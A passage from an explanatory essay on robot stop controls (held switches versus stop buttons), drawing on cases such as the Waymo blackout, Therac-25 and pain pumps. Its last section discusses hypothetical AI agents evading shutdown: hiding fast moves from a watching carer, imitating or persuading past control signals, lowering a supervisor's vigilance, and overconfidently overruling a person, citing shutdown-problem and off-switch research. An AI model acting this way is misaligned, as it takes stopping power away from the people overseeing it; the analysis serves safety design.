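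Lenz and colleagues also made their robot's arms restart automatically after some stops. The arms' own safety systems stop them if, for example, the operator hits something at high speed. Nobody could step in during a competition run without ending it, so the team changed the arms' firmware to let a monitoring program restart them, except after someone has pressed the emergency stop. The operator sees a model of the arm while it restarts, and the arm then moves gradually to match the operator's pose. This saves time after an unnecessary stop, but it could be dangerous if the arm has just hit a person.

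### Cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), nearly a third of the city lost power. Many of the company's driverless taxis then stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that answers were slow, and some cars sat waiting in the road. A car waiting for an answer is under management by consent, because it stays put until a person approves.

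*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five dead traffic lights the cars crossed, though some may have happened elsewhere. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some must have stopped more than once.

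SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. The effect may have been larger, since San Francisco told the state regulator that its records couldn't show its full extent.

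A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Stopped cars also block other cars, which then need help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another and pointed out that staff might have to free certain cars before others could move.

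The formula for comparing the two controls assumes that each stop does the same harm no matter how many other machines have stopped. The power cut shows why that assumption fails for a fleet. One stalled taxi is a nuisance, but hundreds stalled together can close a road during the same emergency that stopped them. A hospital would face the same problem if its robots' held switches all depended on one wireless network.

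Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stopped state that a self-driving car can safely fall back on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Both could be right, since a car that pulls over before asking for help does much less harm if nobody answers.

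During the blackout, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later updated the software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". That presumably means fewer requests, so Waymo reduced the harm from waiting partly by letting the cars make more decisions without human input.

### A car that moved when it should have stayed

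Two years earlier, another driverless car in San Francisco hurt a pedestrian by moving after it had stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it, and dragged her about 6 metres. It was moving at about 7 miles (11 km) an hour, according to California's motor vehicle department, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

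Pulling over was a planned response. Clearing the lane is usually sensible after a light knock from the side, but an engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their response to collisions so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

A rule that cars should always stop where they are would have kept the Cruise car still but left Waymo's cars in the junctions, and a rule that they should always pull over would have done the reverse. Requiring human permission to move is also more practical after a collision than during a blackout. If the Cruise car had needed a remote worker's approval to move after hitting something, that person could have checked the cameras first. Collisions are rare enough for staff to look at each one, whereas a blackout can produce hundreds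 of requests in an evening.

### An approved exit for every action

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine *Automation World*, proposes that engineers define approved exits before an autonomous industrial robot starts work, so that the robot has an agreed response if somebody withdraws permission partway through an action. The reason is that physical actions aren't "atomic". In computing, an atomic operation either happens completely or doesn't happen at all, so cancelling a bank transfer leaves both accounts as they were. A robot that stops halfway through pouring molten plastic leaves a partial pour that nobody wanted.

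Some industrial systems already have planned ways to stop safely. Engineers choose whether a valve opens or closes when it loses power, so that cooling water keeps flowing and fuel shuts off. PackML and ISA-88, standards for packaging machines and batch processes, distinguish between holding, stopping and aborting a job. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check how much of a robot's work these arrangements cover, because they may have been designed for faults and hazards. A robot can also lose permission to continue while it is working perfectly and endangering nobody.

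To test the exits, engineers would withdraw permission at random moments, compare the robot's behaviour with the plan, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved each exit. Random timing is useful because people tend to test the moments they have already thought about. But it takes many tests to find a short dangerous period. If an action lasts 40 seconds and stopping is dangerous for 2 of them, one random test has a 5 per cent chance of finding the problem, and engineers need 59 tests for a 95 per cent chance. If the dangerous period lasts only 0.2 seconds, they need about 600. It makes sense to add tests around the moments when the robot picks up a load, hands it over or puts it down.

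### Lifting a patient out of bed

Suppose a robot slides two padded arms under a 70 kg man, lifts him 30 cm off his bed, carries him sideways and lowers him into a wheelchair. A carer beside him is holding a switch, and she lets go of it at some point during the transfer.

| When she lets go | A suitable exit |
|---|---|
| Before the arms take his weight | Stop at once, then slide the arms out slowly |
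| Just after he leaves the mattress | Lower him back onto the bed |
| Over the gap between bed and chair | Pause, then go to whichever is nearer and clear |
| While he is coming down onto the chair | Keep lowering until the chair holds him |
| After he is seated | Stop, and withdraw the arms once they carry no weight |

If the robot's arms went limp at the top of the lift, the patient would fall 30 cm and land at about 2.4 m/s, possibly missing the mattress. If they locked, he would hang there. Ordinary powered hoists do something similar when a carer lets go of the button, which works because the carer is standing next to the patient and can press it again or use the hoist's manual lowering device. But if she let go because she fainted, the robot's padded arms would keep pressing into his back and thighs until somebody came. Lowering him at 5 cm per second would take six seconds and would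 be better for almost any reason she might have let go.

But if his foot has caught in the bed rail, lowering him could break his ankle, so she needs the robot to hold still. The robot can't tell from an open switch whether she has fainted or seen the foot. One solution is to make the two outer positions of a three-position switch do different things, so that letting go lowers him and squeezing hard freezes the arms. But frightened people may do either, so a separate red button that holds him in place is probably safer.

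A planned retreat to a safe state can make a held switch worth using on a machine that is dangerous to stop. In the earlier comparison, hold-to-continue lost 1.38 per period when stopping was worth −12, which was worse than carrying on unwatched. If a planned retreat raises the value of a stop to −0.5 and nothing else changes, hold-to-continue gains 0.23 per period. Letting go of the switch on such a machine should therefore start the retreat.

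### Who works out the retreat?

The obvious objection to a retreat is that the robot keeps moving after the person has withdrawn permission. If an AI agent plans the retreat, it regains some of the control that letting go was meant to remove. The carer may have let go because the agent was making a mistake, and the agent would then plan the retreat with the same faulty picture of the room. It could also decide that the best exit was to carry the man on to the chair, and she couldn't tell whether it had chosen that for his safety or ignored her. Software can choose the wrong retreat without any bad intent, as the software in Cruise's car did when it chose one for a crash that hadn't happened.

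The designer can address much of this by not leaving the choice to the agent. People approve a few exits in advance, and a separate safety controller picks one based on simple measurements, such as the arms' load and height. The controller also limits the speed and duration of the retreat. If the arms move at no more than 5 cm per second for at most ten seconds, for instance, they can't travel more than half a metre after she lets go, and the red button can still stop them. Pereira and colleagues' robot started a movement only if it had already checked a way to stop. Under the same principle, the lifting robot could start an action only if it had an approved exit from every point along the way.

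That restriction excludes tasks nobody planned for, because they have no approved exits. Yet people want an AI agent in charge of a robot largely because it can handle such tasks. A care robot could lift patients under this rule, but if one slipped between the bed and the wall and had to be lifted in a new way, a person would have to take direct control.

A balancing robot is harder still, because the step that prevents a fall depends on the floor, the load and the robot's speed at that instant. Designers can't store every possible step in advance, so software has to compute the right one after the operator lets go. They can at least give that job to a small, well-tested balance controller and cut off the agent that plans the robot's work. Agility's onboard safety controller is a move in this direction, since it can intervene when Digit's main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.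 But in Digit 5, AI also does some of the person detection used to determine when the robot should kneel, so kneeling still depends partly on the kind of software it is supposed to guard against.

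## Who should hold the control when a machine touches a person

When only the carer has a switch for a lifting robot, the man being lifted can't stop it himself. He may feel his hip twist before she can see anything wrong, but he may also be too drowsy or confused to hold a switch. The designer can give a switch to her, to him or to both.

A professional usually operates a medical machine on a patient, so medicine has long experience of deciding which of them should hold the control. The answer varies by machine.

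| Machine | Who gives the signal | If nobody gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoroscope (moving X-ray pictures) | The doctor holds down a switch or pedal | The X-rays stop |
| Surgical robot | The surgeon keeps their head in the viewer | The instruments hold still |
| Patient-controlled pain pump | The patient presses for each dose | The patient gets no further doses |
| MRI scanner | The patient squeezes a bulb to call for help | The scan continues |
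| Therac-25 radiotherapy machine | The operator presses a key to proceed after a fault | The treatment stays paused |

Much of the variation comes down to who can tell first that something is wrong.

### Controls in the professional's hands

Patients can't feel X-rays, so a patient holding the switch would have no reason to let go. The doctor can at least see when the picture is no longer needed. The American rule in *21 CFR 1020.32 Fluoroscope* (2026) therefore requires a control that the operator has to hold down for the whole exposure. For a series of still pictures, the operator must be able to end the exposures at any time, but the machine may finish the picture it has started, presumably because an incomplete picture would expose the patient to radiation for no benefit.

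A doctor, like a train driver, can keep a foot on the pedal out of habit. American fluoroscopes also sound a signal after every five minutes of X-ray time.

The general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, covers movement as well as radiation. According to a summary in 601help's *Ask the Expert*, any movement that could injure the patient may happen only while the operator continuously operates the control, and every electrically controlled movement also needs an emergency switch. Motorised X-ray tables commonly move only while someone holds a button. An *IEC 60601-1 Test Report* gives a similar rule for power-driven equipment on wheels, where the brakes are normally on and only a continuously held control may release them.

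The summary resembles the standard's older wording. In the third edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), the clause on the hazards of moving parts now treats a held control as one of several acceptable protections where a moving part could trap somebody, along with guards and safe gaps. The standard uses "operator" to mean whoever handles the equipment, so a patient can be one.

A companion standard, IEC 80601-2-77, adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. On Intuitive's da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon looks into a viewer at a console, and the instruments follow the surgeon's hands only while sensors detect the surgeon's head in place. If the surgeon looks up to talk to a nurse, the instruments hold their position, because going limp or backing away could tear tissue they are gripping.

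A head sensor leaves both hands free and ensures that the surgeon is in a position to see, but it doesn't detect whether the surgeon is awake. A surgeon who slumped forward into the viewer might keep the signal going, much as the driver's legs did at Waterfall, and the instruments might follow the surgeon's hands as they fell.

A patient under anaesthetic can't use a control at any point during the operation, so a robot that required the patient to hold a switch would never start. The bedside staff are the obvious people to watch the operation alongside the surgeon, and they matter even more when the surgeon is operating over a network from another city.

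### A pump that sedates the person pressing

After an operation, a patient may get a pump that delivers a small preset dose of morphine or a similar drug at the press of a button. Doctors call this *patient-controlled analgesia*. The pump ignores further presses for a set time after each dose, usually 6 to 15 minutes (Fazio and Firestone, 2020, *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression*). It can also cap the total dose over a longer period.

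Too much of the drug makes people drowsy and then slows their breathing, which can kill them. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *PCA by Proxy* (2005) describes a safety feature that people often overlook: a sedated patient will not press the button, so the drug stops before it reaches a toxic level. Nobody has to hold anything down, but the pump has the same default as a hold-to-continue control, since silence means no more drug. (Some prescriptions add a constant background infusion, which flows whether or not the patient presses and so weakens this protection.)

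The pump is safer in one respect than a robot with a held switch, because the drug that endangers the patient also puts the patient to sleep, and a sleeping patient rarely presses the button by accident. This protection grows stronger as the danger increases, provided that the person who presses the button is the one who gets the drug. The woman in the shower, by contrast, may faint for reasons unrelated to the arm, and her hand might not release the switch.

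### When somebody else presses

A 72-year-old woman received one of these pumps after cancer surgery. It could give her 1 mg of morphine every ten minutes, up to 6 mg an hour. She was restless at first and then barely conscious, and she couldn't say whether she was in pain. Nurses pressed the button for her over the next 48 hours. The hourly cap allowed up to 288 mg in that time. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she suffered brain damage. She died several months later without regaining consciousness.

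The nurses had recorded her vital signs from time to time but didn't recognise her very low blood pressure and shallow breathing as signs of morphine poisoning. Nobody was monitoring the oxygen in her blood.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority also describes a doctor who walked in and found a patient's boyfriend pressing the button. The patient's oxygen saturation, normally above 90 per cent, had fallen to 40. She recovered after staff stopped the pump and gave her oxygen. A nurse had been pressing the button all night for another patient, who was in severe pain while staff changed the bed linen and replied "What button?" when asked about using it.

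Most of these people meant well. Of 15 reports of pressing by proxy in a national database of medication errors, 12 involved family members, two a nurse and one a pharmacist. That is about one in 400 of the 6,069 reports of pain-pump errors mentioned in *JCAHO alert gives new recommendations for PCA* (2005). The true share is probably higher, since a relative who presses the button is unlikely to report it, and staff may never find out.

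The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned them in a 2004 alert about people other than the patient pressing the button for patient-controlled analgesia. It retired the alert in 2016, according to PSNet's *Patient controlled analgesia by proxy* (2016), but Fazio and Firestone still listed pressing by others among the risks in 2020.

If a woman's hand gets tired while she holds the switch that keeps a care robot washing her, a carer may kindly hold it for her. The arm will then keep washing her after she has fallen asleep, because the switch works in anyone's hand. Strapping it to her palm would make it harder for someone else to take over unnoticed, although they could still squeeze her hand.

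Proxy control is sometimes acceptable. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority accepts nurses controlling a patient's pain pump in intensive care if the hospital selects patients carefully and the nurses have proper tools for assessing pain and sedation. Patients who control their own pump stop pressing the button when they fall asleep, which helps protect them from an overdose. A nurse who takes over the button has to replace that protection by checking on the patient. A carer who takes over a robot's switch would also have to check on the person the robot is touching.

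### A death with nobody else at the button

Fazio and Firestone's own case is harder for defenders of patient control to explain. A 69-year-old man had neck surgery, then used a pump containing the strong opioid hydromorphone. The pump had no background infusion, and their account doesn't mention anyone else pressing the button for him. He was awake at 2:45 a.m., but at 4:05 staff found him unresponsive, and he never recovered.

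The man was taking another sedating medicine and his kidneys were working poorly, both of which raised his risk. A more general weakness is that patients decide whether to press according to how they feel now, but a dose takes time to reach its full effect. If it takes 15 minutes and the pump allows a dose every six, a patient can press at the start, after six minutes and after twelve, and take three doses before feeling the full effect of the first.

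A robot that touches people can cause harm they don't feel at the time. A heated massage arm may feel pleasant while it burns someone with poor sensation, and a bruise may not hurt until the next day. A person can use the control to stop the robot in time only if they feel the harm as it happens. Otherwise the robot needs a limit on temperature, pressure or duration that the person can't override by continuing to hold the control.

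Checks by a professional also leave gaps. In 42 per cent of such cases in a database of malpractice claims, a nurse had seen the patient less than two hours before someone discovered the problem. The man with the neck operation went unobserved for at most 80 minutes, and staff had been checking him as often as his orders required. Fazio and Firestone recommend continuous monitoring of oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide for everyone on such a pump. They want a professional to set the limits and a sensor to detect a lapse, even though the patient is in an unusually good position to hold the control.

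### A bulb that calls for help

During an MRI scan, a patient lies in a narrow tube, often for half an hour or more, while the technologist sits in a separate control room. The patient holds a rubber bulb, and squeezing it usually sounds an alarm there. The technologist then talks to the patient over an intercom and decides whether to stop the scan.

The squeeze bulb lets a patient call the technologist during a scan, but the technologist decides whether to stop. This works because most reasons for squeezing, such as panic or a cramp, allow a few seconds for a conversation, and a stopped scan may have to start again. People have less time with a robot arm. If the technologist took five seconds to respond, an arm moving at 250 mm per second would travel 1.25 metres. A bulb on a robot should therefore pause the arm before calling anyone.

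With the squeeze bulb, as with other press-to-stop controls, the scan continues if the patient falls asleep. That is usually harmless, but sedated patients won't squeeze the bulb if their breathing fails, so someone needs to monitor it.

### The proceed key on the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by a Canadian state company, AECL. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found software errors and missing hardware interlocks. The design of the machine's permission prompts made things worse.

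After a serious fault, the operator had to reset the machine. After a fault the software classed as minor, the treatment only paused, and the operator could resume it by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". The machine allowed up to five of these pauses before it required a full reset. Operators learnt to press P because faults were so common. On some days staff at one clinic saw about 40, most of them harmless.

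In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused after a few seconds and the display showed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P to resume treatment, and the machine paused again with the same display. She pressed P four times in all before the machine would no longer resume. The patient had felt burning, and investigators later estimated that she had received dozens of times the intended dose.

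In March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed only 6 of 202 units of radiation delivered, so the operator pressed P to give the rest. The operator couldn't see or hear the patient, because the camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The man had already felt something like an electric shock in his back, and he knew from eight earlier treatments that this wasn't normal. He was trying to get up when the second dose hit his arm, and he died five months later.

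The default was right in both cases, because the treatment would have stayed paused if nobody had pressed anything. Repeated permission failed because the person giving it had learnt that faults meant little and was looking at a false display. Permission from the patient would have been more useful, since he was the only person who knew something had gone wrong.

A stop button wouldn't have saved the patient from the first overdose, which lasted less than a second. It could have prevented the second, but only if the operator couldn't cancel the patient's stop by pressing P. A held switch might have worked better, because a man who has just felt a shock and is climbing off a table will probably drop whatever is in his hand. With either control, the machine should not have resumed without his agreement.

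### Dancers with somebody else at the red button

The same question applies to robots that touch people deliberately. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes five three-day workshops in which professional dancers, some of them disabled, improvised with robot arms. The team, which included four dancers and eight researchers, recorded the sessions, picked out 60 clips of dancers and robots together, and analysed three in detail.

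One dancer moved a robot arm by holding buttons near its end and guiding it, and a second robot arm copied the movement beside another dancer. The first dancer therefore had a hold-to-continue control over a robot that was touching somebody else. Two other people each watched one robot with a red emergency stop button at hand.

The recorded stop happened in February 2024, while the team was testing a robot before a dance. By mistake, somebody replayed a movement recorded on the other arm, which had more free space around it. The clip lasts 40 seconds:

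- **At the start,** a dancer is leaning back on cushions beside the robot, with their prostheses off. The woman in charge of the red button has her hand poised over it.
- **After 20 seconds,** the dancer draws in both arms and glances at her. The person running the software makes a worried noise and stands up.
- **After 27 seconds,** the arm reaches its highest point and turns quickly towards the dancer's legs.
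- **After 29 seconds,** it comes close to the dancer's left thigh. She presses the button, and the arm freezes with a loud clunk.

The other robot kept moving. Nobody was hurt, but it was close. The woman at the button said "sorry" and later told the team she had feared she hadn't pressed it properly. She had also worried about shutting the robot down while a dancer was enjoying themselves. The cushions the team had added for safety may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

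About nine seconds before the stop, several people showed concern, but nobody spoke. If the dancer had been holding an enabling device, the arm might have stopped sooner, or it might never have moved, because a resting dancer would have had no reason to squeeze the switch. But a dancer needs both hands, and someone drawing in their arms to protect themselves might grip the switch harder.

On the same day, an arm swung into a dancer's back during an improvisation. The dancer guiding the first arm had her eyes closed. The button-holder had her hand over the button and looked distressed, but she didn't press it. She later explained that the dancer seemed to be taking risks on purpose, and she wasn't sure her own discomfort was a good enough reason to stop. The dancer called part of that improvisation one of the nicest moments they'd had with the robot.

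A stop there would have overridden someone who wanted to go on. The team discussed whether an expert in robotics or an expert in dance should hold the button, and one member observed that three people would have three different stopping points. Benford and colleagues conclude that whoever holds the button must know both the dancer and the robot well enough to tell a risk the dancer has chosen from one the dancer hasn't noticed. They also warn against being overprotective towards disabled people. The clips show how much an onlooker has to guess, but not which arrangement is safest, since the team didn't try giving the dancers their own stop buttons.

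### A robot at home with the stop in other hands

Henry Evans, a man in his fifties, can't speak or walk after a stroke. He can move his head a little, bend his left elbow slightly and press a button with his left thumb. In 2016, Grice and Kemp put a PR2, a human-sized robot with two arms on a wheeled base, in his home for a week (*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, 2018). He controlled it through a web page for about 22 and a half hours, using a head tracker and one mouse button. The robot helped him shave, eat yogurt, scratch his head and put lotion on his legs.

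The researchers trained Henry's wife, Jane, to use the robot's emergency stops. Two of the researchers also lived in the house, watched every session, and kept the robot's safety stop engaged between sessions. Their paper describes no emergency stop for Henry. He also couldn't shout for someone to stop the robot, so in an emergency he depended on somebody noticing.

He did have a good deal of control over ordinary movement. Driving was hold-to-continue: the robot moved only while he held down the mouse button with his thumb. Its arms moved one step per click, and he could set the step to 1.5, 4, 11 or 25 cm. If he did nothing, the robot finished its step and waited. The choice of step size mattered because 25 cm is longer than a face. The researchers had also padded the grippers, made the arms yield more easily and kept them slow.

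The week passed without a serious incident, but Henry irritated his skin when he tried to shave under his chin. The study had one user, and two researchers were always present, so it can't show how safe the arrangement would be in everyday life. Henry also wanted to do without a carer for a while, which he couldn't do if a carer always had to be there to watch and press the stop.

His favourite use of the robot suggests a way round this. He had it hold a hairbrush and a towel near his head, so that he could scratch his head and wipe his mouth whenever he liked. One session lasted about two and a half hours. The robot stayed still while he moved, so he could end the contact without a switch by moving his head away.

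### People who cannot grip, speak or stay awake

Many of the people who would gain most from a care robot can't hold an ordinary switch, and for some of them an on-screen stop button is a poor substitute. In a companion study, Grice and Kemp had 15 people with similarly severe impairments operate a PR2 over the internet, each with their usual method of controlling a computer. Most used a trackball, touchpad, mouse or head tracker, but one used eye gaze, one voice commands and one a stick held in the mouth.

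Their pointing speed, measured using Fitts's law, ranged from 0.71 to 4.58 bits per second. Reaching a button about seven button-widths away takes roughly 3 bits, so the fastest person would need about 0.7 seconds and the slowest about 4.2, not counting the time to notice the danger. In that time, an arm moving at 250 mm per second would travel 16 cm for the fastest person and more than a metre for the slowest. A stop control for these users shouldn't depend on pointing, so a click anywhere on the screen could stop the arm.

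A held signal avoids the pointing, but each substitute for a grip has its own errors.

A gaze control would let the robot move only while the person looks at a mark on a screen. People blink about 15 times a minute, or about 150 times during a ten-minute wash. The system has to ignore these short gaps, so the arm would also keep moving for a moment after the person looks away on purpose. The person also can't watch the arm while looking at the mark. Using the arm as the target would solve that problem, but a frightened person may well stare at the arm, which would keep it moving.

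**Breath.** Some people steer a wheelchair by sipping and puffing on a tube. Nobody can blow steadily for ten minutes, so one puff often keeps the chair moving until the next command, which makes the control press-to-stop. A robot arm could instead stop unless it gets a puff every few seconds, but someone who is choking or short of breath needs it to stop at once.

**Muscle signals.** Electrodes on the skin can detect a muscle tensing even if the limb hardly moves. If a computer reads the signal ten times a second and is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes about 60 mistakes in a ten-minute wash. If the person is holding on throughout, each mistake is a nuisance stop. Waiting for several "release" readings in a row before stopping helps less than it seems to, because mistakes come in runs when sweat or a loose electrode spoils many readings at once.

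The opposite mistake, taking a spasm for a deliberate squeeze, is more dangerous because the arm keeps going when the person is trying to stop it. A designer can make one kind of mistake rarer by accepting more of the other, and should measure both for each user, because a group average is little use for somebody whose spasms are unusually strong.

Some tasks are meant to be done while the person is asleep. A robot that turns a bedridden patient every few hours to prevent pressure sores would have to wake him each time if he had to hold the control. Stopping also carries a risk, since a patient who isn't turned may develop a sore. Safety therefore has to depend mostly on a carer's control, limits that keep the movement gentle, and sensors, and the patient needs a way to object if he wakes up partway through.

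### Giving both people a control

A robot can take signals from both the carer and the person it touches, such as a woman in the shower. If both have to hold a switch, there will be nearly twice as many nuisance stops as when only one does. If she holds the switch and the carer has a stop button, there will be few extra nuisance stops.

The second arrangement also makes better use of what each person knows. She can feel when the sponge touches a sore spot, and the carer can see when the stool is slipping. Suppose she would notice nine in ten problems in time, and the carer would notice half. If these chances are independent, both would miss only one problem in twenty. The real benefit would be smaller if they tend to miss the same things, or if each pays less attention because the other is watching.

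If the patient can't reliably hold a switch, the roles can be reversed so that the carer holds it and the patient has a large button, a bulb or some other signal that pauses the robot. Both arrangements need a rule for when the two people disagree. The obvious rule is that either person can stop the robot, and that a robot holding someone up makes a planned retreat instead of freezing.

Restarting needs more care. The proceed key let an operator override a patient who was already trying to get away, so a carer alone shouldn't be able to cancel a stop made by someone who can still decide for themselves. When a patient with severe dementia keeps stopping a wash that he needs, the carer may have to decide for him, as carers do without robots. She should have to come to his side and look at him before the arm moves again.

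### China's proposed rule on intimate contact

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that users would have to actively confirm intimate physical interaction. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, adds that they would have to do so in advance. The proposal is aimed at robots that work closely with people, including in elderly care and childcare. Robot makers such as UBTech and Unitree are helping to draft the standard. The public has until 9 December to comment.

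This rule about touch is clearer than anything in most robot standards, and it lets the user decide instead of a professional. The rule covers how contact starts, but neither report mentions a way to withdraw the confirmation once the robot has begun. The standard would require a one-touch control for turning off a robot's emotional mode, though. The ministry has proposed eight other humanoid standards alongside this one, including one on mechanical safety, and a stop control could appear there.

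China's science ministry issued separate guidelines two days earlier. According to Xinhua's summary, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should provide for manual intervention so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary. That would include stopping a robot halfway through a wash, but it is unclear from the summary whether the person being washed must be able to do so.

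The word "user" leaves a similar gap. In a home, the user may be the daughter who bought and set up the robot, while the person it touches is her father. If her confirmation counts, the rule lets her consent for him, which carries the same danger as a relative pressing the button on a patient's pain pump.

Prior confirmation could still let the woman in the shower rule out her neck before the arm starts, which a held switch can't do. Surgery has to rely on prior consent because the patient will be unconscious, and a surgeon stays responsible throughout. A humanoid washing someone who is awake has no such reason to stop asking for consent after the person first agrees.

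## Whether an AI agent can learn to get round either control

When a worker tapes down a switch or wedges a pedal, the machine plays no part in it. A press brake, which bends sheet metal, has no goal that its guard could obstruct. But stopping an AI agent trained to finish washes interferes with its goal, so the agent may come to act in ways that make a stop less likely. It could learn this by trial and error, without any fear of being switched off, if behaviour that avoided stops earned more reward during training.

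### What an agent gains under each control

Under press-to-stop, an agent can carry on as long as no press reaches the robot. It therefore benefits if nobody can get to the button, the signal is lost, or the supervisor never sees a reason to press. An agent could learn to hide those reasons even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a robot arm's training rewards finished washes, and a carer stops the arm whenever she sees it move too fast. The arm may learn to move fast only when she is looking elsewhere.

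Under hold-to-continue, the arm stops when the signal is lost, so a dead battery or a carer who lets go of the switch and leaves the room doesn't help the agent keep the arm moving. The agent can keep it moving if the signal continues after the operator has stopped paying attention, if something imitates the signal, or if the agent persuades the operator to keep holding the switch.

| What happens | Press-to-stop | Hold-to-continue |
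|---|---|---|
| The operator stops watching | The robot continues | The robot continues if the hand stays closed |
| The link fails | The robot continues, unless the button sends a heartbeat | The robot stops |
| Something imitates the operator's signal | The robot stops | The robot continues |
| The agent reassures the operator | The robot continues | The robot continues |

Blocking a signal is usually easier than imitating one. A metal trolley can block a radio message by accident, but nothing produces a valid message by accident if each one has to include a number the robot recently sent. Hold-to-continue and stop buttons with a heartbeat are therefore harder for an agent that would gain from carrying on to get round than a stop button without one.

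The general argument that agents will resist being stopped is that most goals are easier to reach for an agent that is still running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley (2024) made the argument more exact in *The shutdown problem*. He looked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

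Thornley also proved that a more patient agent will give up more now to influence whether the button is pressed later. A patient washing robot might wash more slowly this month if that made the carer less watchful next month.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the short argument establishes this. An agent can have many goals at once, and one of them may be to respect what people want. He gives the example of his dog, who drops what he has picked up on a walk when told to, even though he would rather eat it. Thorstad is mainly arguing against using the shutdown problem as evidence that AI could cause human extinction, a claim that needs much stronger assumptions than the claim that a robot arm may be slow to stop. He also drops Thornley's rule against causing a press. That makes sense for a care robot, which ought to ask somebody to stop it if it detects that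 its gripper is failing.

### The off-switch game

An agent could also have a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, and she knows U. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

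Suppose the arm could wash the woman's neck. Washing it is worth +4 if she would like it and −6 if her neck is sore, and the agent assigns each case a probability of 0.5.

- **Acting without asking** yields ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1.
- **Switching off** yields 0.
- **Deferring to her** yields ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, because she allows the wash if her neck is fine and stops it if it isn't.

Deferring never does worse than the better of the other two, provided she chooses well:

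**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)**

E means the average over everything the agent thinks possible. On the left, she picks the better option after learning U, while on the right the agent commits to one option in advance. The two sides are equal only if the agent is sure that the action isn't harmful, or sure that it isn't beneficial. Otherwise her decision gives the agent useful information, so it has a reason to keep the switch working.

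This reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. The table uses the same values, +4 and −6, to compare a person who always chooses correctly with one who does so nine times in ten.

| Agent's belief that her neck is fine | Acts without asking | Defers to a perfect judge | Defers to a judge who is right 90% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.39 |
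| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 3.56 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the agent's expected payoff is higher if it ignores a person who is wrong one time in ten. If its confidence is mistaken and the real odds are even, ignoring her yields −1 on average, while deferring to her yields 1.5.

Some people judge much worse than that. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent suggest that people approve about 97 per cent of requests in general and 86 per cent of dangerous ones. If the woman approved good and bad washes at those rates, deferring to her at even odds would yield −0.64, so the agent would do better to switch itself off than to ask her.

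Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes overrule the person. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent may also overrule a competent adult. Making the agent very unsure of what people want has a drawback too, because an agent with no idea of their preferences can't choose anything useful to propose. In the researchers' simulations, this drawback grew with the number of actions the agent had to choose between.

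### Lapses and slipping hands

Failures of the two controls affect this game differently. Suppose the woman always judges correctly when she is paying attention, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that her neck is fine.

With a stop button, she misses one proposal in ten, and the arm carries on as if she had approved. Deferring then yields 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 3.77, which is still more than the 3.5 from acting without asking. It would stay higher unless she missed every proposal. A missed proposal leaves the agent no worse off, because the arm does what it would have done without asking.

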